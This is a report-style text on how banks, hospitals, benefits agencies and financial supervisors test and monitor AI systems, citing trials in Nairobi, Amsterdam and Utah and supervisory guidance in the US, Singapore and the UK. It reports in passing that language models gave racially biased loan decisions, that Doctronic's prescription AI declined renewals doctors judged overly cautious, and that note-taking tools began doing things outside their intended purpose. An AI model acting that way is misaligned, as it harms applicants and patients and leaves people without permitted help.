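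| How the application indicated race | Extra instruction | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated outright | None | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Stated outright | Use no bias | None detectable | 0.14 points |
| Stated outright | Comply with fair-lending law | About 2.5 points | About 0.25 points |
| Applicant's name | None | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Applicant's city | None | Not significant | 0.06 points |

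The plain instruction worked better than the legal one, though many compliance departments would probably have preferred the legal one. The researchers tested both on applications that stated race, but a bank's system will more often receive only names and addresses. The bank would have to test separately whether an instruction removes the smaller gaps that arise from those.

The models in this study are from 2024 or earlier, and there are signs of improvement since. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, varied only the names on mortgage applications and found no racial bias in the outputs of the open-weight models they tested, but the models' internal calculations still contained racial associations. Retraining a model on a bank's past decisions could conceivably bring the gap back.

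No loan officer took part in either study. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system, and they followed the advice in 55% of cases regardless of which system gave it. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

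Even a careful loan officer could miss the gap, because they see each applicant only once, with one name and one race. Bowen and colleagues could measure it because they had thousands of matched applications to compare.

### Public officials

Some experiments with officials predate their use of language models. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But they were more likely to follow an unfavourable prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suspected that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

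In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers tended to follow a mock predictive-policing system when its advice matched their own judgement. Explaining the advice did not increase their trust in it. Following advice selectively is a different problem from automation bias, but it also weakens oversight, because an official will see no reason to object to advice that reflects a prejudice they share.

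*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot advice on 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

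Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly. Those using the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accuracy) averaged 57%, and those using the most accurate (96% to 100%) averaged 76%. Across all the chatbots, the average gain was 21 percentage points. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement of 40%, which is higher because it is a percentage of the unaided group's score.

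Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got 75% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this by about 10 points, to 85%, but a wrong one lowered it by about 45 points, to 30%. A chatbot would therefore have to be right on more than four in five easy questions to improve caseworkers' accuracy on them. These figures are rough because they come from only four easy questions.

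Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect that a lack of trust causes it. But caseworkers also accepted bad advice, so they probably couldn't tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and that rate did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

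The experiment was easier than real work in some ways. Caseworkers didn't have to phrase their own questions, and the researchers had chosen clear suggestions. The real chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% on multiple-choice questions but 76% on a subset of them answered in free text. About 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because caseworkers in real offices are often distracted too.

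A trial is a better test of a tool than asking staff whether they like it. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and employers. Eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims each worked on past claims, with the tool one week and without it the next. Quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

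All eight officials rated the tool useful, but it cut average drafting time by only four seconds, and reviewers saw no significant improvement in quality. Two officials wrote better drafts with the tool, and both said it often suggested topics they might have missed. It may therefore mainly help staff who would otherwise overlook things.

Reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to the questions officials had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, but they also preferred the drafts officials wrote unaided during the trial, by 56% to 26%. Without this control group, the agency could easily have declared the tool a success. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the officials may have been unusually expert, or taken more care because they were in a trial. The officials also had no backlog of live claims. The tool might help a hurried beginner more, but testing that would need a separate trial.

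### Whether better models close the gap

Gosciak and colleagues set the chatbot's accuracy themselves, so their results provide some evidence about models that don't exist yet. Caseworkers averaged 73.2% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and 76.3% with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate. Once a chatbot is fairly accurate, improving it further seems to help caseworkers only slightly, and the gap between its accuracy and theirs widens. A more accurate model still gives fewer wrong suggestions, which matters most on the easy questions.

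Newer models may be better at another part of the job, getting the facts out of patients. Models score higher on HealthBench when they ask about missing details, and the top scores have risen a lot since 2025. But the simulated patients in the Oxford trial were a poor guide to real ones, so a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that patients now get better help. Repeating the trial with a current model would provide much better evidence, and it wouldn't cost much, since Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or less than £3,000 in total.

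### Human review as a safeguard

The previous chapter showed how much an independent check can reduce the risk. A reviewer who has already read the system's answer is not independent of it, yet many organisations treat a human in the loop (a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it) as a separate layer of protection.

Suppose a benefits chatbot gets 10% of easy questions wrong. Unaided caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial missed 25% of easy questions. If the chatbot's answers had no influence on them, they would also miss a quarter of the questions it got wrong, or 2.5% of all easy questions. But caseworkers who were shown a wrong suggestion answered about 70% of easy questions incorrectly. At that rate, both would be wrong on 7% of easy questions, nearly three times as many.

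Reviewers can also make a good system's answers worse. In the same trial, chatbots that were at least 96% accurate led to final answers that were only 76% accurate. An agency that counts overrides as proof of careful oversight should therefore check how many were right.

Human oversight sometimes works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite child-welfare staff in the UK who corrected bad advice from an algorithm. In the researchers' own experiment, however, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. One plausible difference is that child-welfare staff know things about a family that the software doesn't. The researchers want the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

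A hospital could run such a test by planting known errors in some of the drafts its doctors review, then counting how many errors the doctors catch and how many good drafts they make worse. It could also have some doctors write down the key facts, such as medication changes, before they see the draft. This would keep their judgement more independent, though it might use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

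Tests with planted errors won't reveal a racial gap in interest rates. To look for one, a bank should compare final decisions, rather than the model's output, across groups of applicants, because loan officers may have removed some of the model's bias or added their own.

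## Pilots, live trials and monitoring

In most of the experiments in the previous chapter, nobody's treatment, loan or benefits depended on the answers. To find out how a system performs in real work, an organisation has to bring it closer to real decisions, and it can do this in steps. The hospital with the discharge-note tool might take these five:

| Step | What the hospital does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
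| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective run | Runs the tool on last year's admissions | Errors on the hospital's own mix of patients | Slow replies, gaps in live data, doctors' reactions |
| Shadow deployment | Runs the tool on today's patients but hides the drafts | Faults in live data and connections | Doctors' reactions |
| Supervised pilot | Shows drafts to doctors on two wards, who check every one | How doctors use the drafts, and whether they save time | Rare harms, and what happens once the checking relaxes |
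| Staged release | Adds one ward at a time and checks a sample of notes | Differences between wards, problems of scale | Errors in the notes that nobody samples |
| Continuous monitoring | Tracks errors, complaints and corrections for as long as the tool runs | Drift, and rare harms that somebody reports | Harms that nobody notices |

### Old records and whole applications

A retrospective run is cheap and can show that a model performs worse than its supplier reported. Epic, a US company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, supplied a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured how often the model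 gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. The result was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing.

The model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of those cases, and the model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The lesson about suppliers' figures also applies to language models, although this model was not one. Any hospital with good records could have run the same check before turning the alerts on.

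Testing the product on old records covers the whole product only if the hospital connects everything the product will use. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested complete applications for this reason. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that people tolerate fewer errors in a clinical tool than in a customer-service chatbot, and that every connection to existing data and processes adds a place where the product can fail.

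According to TechNode Global, the risks varied with the industry, language, culture and organisation, which made it difficult to choose what to test, and the pilot's organisers recommend involving subject experts throughout. The voluntary starter kit that followed initially covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*: invented content, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. The list does not name omissions, the main worry with discharge notes, so a hospital would have to add them. These lessons help a buyer to design tests, but they are not evidence of how often such products fail in use.

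### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, took its AI Consult tool through most of the five steps. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who see patients after three years of training and a one-year internship. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced an AI decision support tool in its clinics. Staff first audited 100 random cases in which clinicians had used an earlier version, and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, a sample of that size could rule out only rates of unsafe advice above about 3%. Penda then rebuilt the tool and gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow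 mode, which recorded alerts but did not show them.

In the first month of live use, so many clinicians used the tool at once that its replies arrived too late to be useful. Earlier testing had missed this fault. Staff discovered it by sitting with clinicians at work, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Shadow mode also showed that the alerts were changing very little at first, with 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ending with an unresolved red alert. After the repair and some coaching, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Without the hidden alerts for comparison, Penda could not have told whether the improvement came from the tool or from easier cases.

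Independent doctors then rated a random sample of the study's nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the seven weeks after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By these doctors' standards, treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. The ratings were noisy because doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

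GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians with the tool may have learned to write notes that suit a language model. An organisation that uses a similar model to monitor an AI tool should expect the results to overstate the tool's benefits.

Shadow deployment also raises an ethical problem because clinicians can't see the tool's alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the shadow group, and the tool had raised several red alerts. A baby in the other group also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable. Before starting a shadow test, a hospital should decide whether someone will watch for signs of immediate danger and step in, which would make the comparison less clean.

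Fewer recorded errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI decision support tool with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw number was slightly higher with the tool (102 against 94). A co-author of the trial paper told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

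The trial's reviewers linked none of its 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But with 4,693 patients in the tool's group, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 1,600 patients by the rule of three, or around 250 harms a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. There is good evidence that the tool improves clinicians' notes and plans, but no clear evidence yet that it improves patients' health.

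### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It was a machine-learning model with 15 inputs, trained on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the program's history from the city's documents and tests the city ran for the journalists.

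The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had chosen to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of the gap disappeared.

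From June to August 2023, the model screened all new applications and investigators acted on the results. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased and the share that found something barely changed, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations that found more errors. The city shelved the project that November.

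The excess of investigations probably arose because the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff using the old manual process flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and with only three months of applications, chance may have played a part. The city also had no comparison group, because the model had completely replaced the manual process. Sending a random tenth of applications through the old process would have provided one.

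The choice of measure also mattered. Of the applicants the original model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch did not need investigating, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants from the start. An agency should therefore choose its measure, as well as its pass mark, before a pilot begins. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen metrics and attributes its ending to the city council's concerns. Lighthouse Reports' figures make it hard to accept that the results were positive on those metrics.

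### Trials run by regulators

Regulators have started to run their own trials, which differ widely in how much they expose people to the systems being tested. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven technologies, including AI note-taking, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Developers test their products on old or simulated data, sometimes in a clinical setting, but the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* explains that these tests don't affect patients' care.

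The Airlock found that products built on language models start to do things outside their intended purpose unless guardrails prevent it. For example, a note-taking tool might begin to suggest diagnoses, which nobody had tested it for. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the regulator advised on the tests but the developers carried out all the testing and analysis, so the results do not give buyers an independent check.

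The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose wider policy the next chapter covers, runs an AI Live Testing scheme. Firms try out services in real-world conditions with the regulator's oversight and help from a technical partner, Advai (Towers of the FCA, 2026). The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms (FCA, 2025). The first included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The second began in April 2026 with uses such as payments by AI agents and detecting money laundering. The FCA will publish its evaluation in early 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge the results.

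Utah's pilot is the riskiest of the three because real patients receive medicines through it. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it won't intervene.

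In Doctronic's Utah pilot of AI prescription refills, doctors' checks relax in three phases, but published accounts differ on the thresholds. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 decisions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

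Even if every renewal for 250 patients were safe, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be as high as about one in 83, by the rule of three. After 1,250 patients with no unsafe renewals, that upper limit would fall to about one in 420. A threshold of 250 patients in each drug class would therefore provide much more evidence. It would also prevent a good record with blood-pressure pills from counting as evidence that antidepressant renewals are safe.

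Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor checked the renewals the first had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they had presumably seen the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment.

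When the AI declined to renew, doctors called 31% of its decisions overly cautious. A co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the 91% figure would no longer apply, because the extra approvals would come from cases the tested version would have declined.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. An outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities. The State of Utah's later slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that the state had removed one drug from the list, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

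The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The physicians' association ACP objects that agreement rates alone can't establish that the tool is safe without a doctor, and that a refill request is sometimes a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Agreement rates would not reflect these missed chances if the reviewing doctor saw only what the AI had collected. The state has nevertheless expanded the experiment, and by October 2026 it also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

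### When the supplier changes the model

The Nairobi trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared about a year after the last patient enrolled. By then developers had released several stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the results apply to one model version and should not be treated as a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A clinic that buys the tool today with a newer model will probably get a better product, but one the trial didn't test.

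An organisation can delay this problem by version pinning, which means its software keeps requesting one dated version of the model instead of switching to the supplier's updates. A bank should ask for this in its contract, along with notice before the supplier retires the version. However, a bank that pins a version also misses improvements and safety fixes. Pinning also doesn't prevent drift from other sources, such as new products, new kinds of fraud or staff who stop reading the output. Even the careful Nairobi trial had a configuration error that briefly gave some control-group clinicians access to the tool.

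Before the bank switches versions, it should re-run the tests from the original release, plus some new cases. It can then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. If the two give materially different answers in 300 of 10,000 conversations, staff need to read only those 300 to see what has changed. The comparison won't find errors that both versions make, but switching doesn't introduce those errors.

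Unannounced drift is harder to catch. Suppose the hospital's tool normally makes a serious omission in 1% of discharge notes. Doctors check a random 100 notes a week, and the hospital rolls back to the previous version if they find four or more bad notes in one week. At the normal 1% rate, this would trigger a rollback by chance about once a year. If the rate tripled to 3%, it would take nearly three weeks on average to trigger one. At 50 notes a day, the tool would have produced about 30 bad notes by then. The checks would take 17 hours of doctors' time every week.

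The hospital can add faster triggers that need no marking, such as a jump in response times or in the number of drafts that doctors rewrite. It should also write down who can order a rollback and rehearse doing one, because a hasty rollback can make matters worse, as happened at Knight Capital.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

These cases give some support to the argument for releasing systems earlier and monitoring them closely. The FDA has also raised questions about this tradeoff (see the chapter on health regulators). No earlier test had predicted the slow replies in Nairobi or the reversed bias in Amsterdam. Delay can also harm people, as the hidden alerts about the patient with chest pain suggest. Hospital Management reports that the MHRA's first Airlock pilot also stressed monitoring after release, both for changes in performance and for users who rely too much on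 a product.

Critics answer that the first users bear the risk. In Amsterdam's live pilot, people whom the model wrongly flagged faced investigations in which officials could demand bank statements or visit their homes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) at least requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain.

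Many harms leave no signal. In the Nairobi study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were content as long as they got medicine. A monitoring system that counted outside visits as failures would therefore have scored inappropriate prescribing as better. In Utah, Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who falls ill months later may not connect the illness with a refill.

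Monitoring can replace some of the evidence otherwise needed before release when harm is quick to appear and easy to undo. A bank whose chatbot misquotes a fee will hear from customers and can refund them. A benefits agency whose chatbot discourages valid claims will not hear from the people who gave up, so it needs stronger evidence before release. After release, it also needs to look for harm, for example by having staff check random conversations and phone some of the people who asked about a benefit but never applied.

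Either organisation has little reason to skip the retrospective run and the shadow deployment, since both are cheap and neither lets the system's mistakes reach a customer or claimant. It is harder to decide how long people should keep checking every case. Utah's state office can end its pilot at any time and for any reason, but it can act only on problems that the company, the reviewers or the patients have noticed.

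## What financial supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors asked for evidence about models long before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans, spot fraud and estimate future losses, and one faulty model can lead to thousands of bad decisions. Supervisors therefore expect banks to practise model risk management, a set of routines for finding out what a model gets wrong and limiting the damage. Authorities in the United States, Singapore and the UK draw on these routines but differ on how far to extend them to language models.

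### Model risk management

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, describes current US routines for managing model risk. A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to show what could go wrong with each. It then ranks them by materiality, which depends on how much business relies on a model's output and what the output is used for. A model that approves $5 billion of mortgages a year would go in the top tier, while one that forecasts daily visits to a branch would go in the bottom tier, where the bank may only need to monitor it.

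Reviewers validate the important models, normally before anyone uses them. They first check conceptual soundness, or whether the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. A model of loan defaults built only on data from boom years should fail this check, even if its predictions have been accurate so far.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what actually happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 260 do. If the prediction were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20, so the bank should look for a cause. The cause may be a recession, when defaults aren't independent, but the bank still has to adjust the model or stop relying on it. Monitoring repeats the comparison as customers, products and markets change.

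"Effective challenge" means that experts question a model throughout its life. The agencies want these experts to have relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Organisations can easily neglect the last requirement. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, lawyers and tribunal members correctly identified the fault, but the scheme ran for years because managers could ignore them.

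These routines suit language models less well than models that predict defaults. A bank's records show when a borrower defaults, but nobody automatically records whether a chatbot explained a fee correctly, so the bank has to pay people to mark a sample of conversations. Conceptual soundness is also hard to judge when the supplier won't reveal the model's training data. The Federal Reserve and its partners accept substitutes, such as benchmarking against other models, and say the principles still apply to models bought from suppliers. But two language models may make the same mistakes, as two models used as judges can.

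Outcomes analysis can also miss unfair lending, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model could wrongly turn away Black applicants for years and still predict defaults accurately among the people it accepted. The agencies define model risk by its "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are mostly losses, accounting errors and poor decisions by the bank. A lender that wants to know about harm to applicants needs a separate test, such as the comparison of approval rates that Earnest allegedly failed to make.

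### The American exclusion

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026 as SR 26-2, together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

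The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. But the agencies reserve the right, in a footnote, to act if weak model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

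The guidance's third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI are still covered. Suppose a bank uses a language model to extract applicants' incomes from their letters, and an older statistical model then scores each application. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. A validator could still examine the extracted incomes, because the agencies treat input quality as a source of model risk. If the language model makes the whole decision instead, the validator no longer has this basis for checking its output, though the risk is probably greater.

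The agencies still expect banks to control the excluded tools through their ordinary risk management. The OCC also announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request only collects answers from the industry, so any resulting guidance will take longer.

American Banker, a trade newspaper, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with agents. An opinion piece in the same paper, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks despite the exclusion.

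An inventory, an independent review and continued monitoring would be just as useful for an agent that pays invoices, whatever model it runs on. Since none of the guidance is enforceable, applying those parts to generative AI would have placed little burden on banks. Supervisors did have some reason to wait before giving detailed advice about agents. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, but detailed advice about agents from April 2026 might already look dated. Banks can also come to treat guidance as a fixed routine. In 2025 the OCC had to explain to small banks that it did not require them to validate every model every year.

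Two other American projects partly fill the gap. In February 2026 the US Treasury published a voluntary AI risk framework for financial services, which the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, had developed with banks and other firms. It turns NIST's general advice on AI risk into 230 control objectives, more of which apply to firms that rely more heavily on AI. Insurance is regulated mainly by the states, and their regulators' national association has been piloting an evaluation tool in about a dozen of them. Examiners use it to ask an insurer how much AI it uses, who oversees it, how the riskiest systems work and what data they use. Regulators can use the answers to decide what to examine further, but not to determine how often a system is wrong.

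### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Firms should meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities by 7 October 2028.

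The later date matters most for testing, which MAS placed among the life-cycle controls in its November 2025 consultation draft. Techgoondu (2025), a Singapore technology site, reported at the time that the planned transition was 12 months. Banks therefore appear to have gained an extra year for the work that would produce most of the evidence.

MAS explained its thinking in most detail in the draft. According to *From principles to practice*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, MAS wanted each firm to list its uses of AI and rate them on three factors: impact (the damage a failure could do), complexity (which depends on the technology and the data), and reliance (how much the system does on its own and how closely people oversee it). Reliance has no equivalent in the American agencies' account of materiality, but it makes a large difference for language models. A model that drafts an email for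 a banker to edit would get a very different rating from the same model sending payments unsupervised.

Testing then had to be proportionate to the rating. For AI from an outside supplier, Mondaq reports, the draft called for firms to test the AI in their own use, including with their own data. If the supplier disclosed too little, the firm was to compensate with additional tests. For example, if a supplier won't reveal how its chatbot handles hidden instructions, the bank would have to test this itself by attacking the chatbot. This is a sensible approach when the supplier knows the model and the buyer knows the use, although a small insurer may struggle to do it well.

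MAS also proposed that contracts should give firms audit rights and require suppliers to disclose when they introduce AI. Without that disclosure, a routine update to a bank's ordinary document software can add a language model that summarises loan files, and nobody will have recorded it in the inventory.

For systems already in use, Fintech News Singapore lists drift detection, early-warning triggers, a way to switch the system off, and fresh validation after significant changes. A bank could meet these expectations with the rollback plan in the previous chapter if it treated a supplier's new model version as a significant change.

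The main expectations in the final guidelines are much the same as in the draft. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists clear accountability, management of risks across the life cycle, control of third-party AI, and proportionality. Firms remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

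The guidelines aren't law, but Hogan Lovells expects MAS to use routine inspections to assess how firms handle AI. How supervisors treat the guidance probably differs more between Singapore and the United States than the wording does. A Singapore bank without an AI inventory in 2028 can expect questions about it, while an American bank that doesn't follow SR 26-2 won't be criticized for that alone.

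The hardest question under proportionality is how much testing a high rating calls for, and each bank has to answer it for itself. A bank might run 50 conversations without a failure and consider that proportionate, though by the rule of three this can't rule out a failure rate of 6%. MAS was more specific about methods in an earlier review of firms' practices, from December 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* mentions sensitivity analysis (changing an input slightly to see how far the output moves), checks on subgroups of customers, stress tests, simulated attacks and performance thresholds.

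Two handbooks from March 2026 add practical detail. MAS published the first on 20 March as part of an AI risk management toolkit. A consortium that included 24 banks, insurers and other firms wrote it under Project MindForge, which MAS launched in 2023. It contains 17 broad recommendations, each with actions that a firm can adapt, and case studies from consortium members. The law firm Linklaters describes a shorter version for executives, with practices for third-party AI, testing before release, monitoring and managing changes.

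The Association of Banks in Singapore followed four days later with a handbook on guardrails, the filters and limits that restrict a generative model's inputs, outputs and actions. According to Rajah & Tann, it comes with a spreadsheet of controls for each stage of a system's life and works through two use cases. It makes sense for bankers to write such handbooks because they know which controls are practical. But they also have an interest in describing what they already do as good practice, so MAS will need to check the advice against failures as well as what most firms find convenient.

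Singapore is still developing its guidance on AI agents. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reports on a joint project to develop a framework for them. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would help. MAS evidently agrees with the American agencies that agents are changing quickly. It chose to cover them with general principles now and add the detail later.

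### The UK's reliance on existing duties

The FCA, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, does not intend to write rules specifically for AI and relies mainly on two general regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm. If a firm's chatbot steers people into unsuitable loans, the firm may have broken the Consumer Duty, and the FCA can ask the executive answerable for that part of the firm to explain.

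Firms liked this approach but struggled to work out what the duties meant for AI in practice, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and schemes such as AI Live Testing. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails). Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet expectations.

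The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, had already left both regimes unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the FCA would also examine the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities it regulates and those it doesn't. That boundary matters when people ask a general-purpose chatbot about their pensions, because a bank would have to answer to the FCA for bad advice but the chatbot's developer might not.

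The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has a closer equivalent to the American guidance in its model risk statement, SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model performs poorly.

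The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one. In SR 26-2, a model has to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The PRA also includes models with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes an assessment of a borrower could well count, and the bank would then have to validate it. But the PRA's statement dates from before most banks used such systems, and it gives little help with grading written answers.

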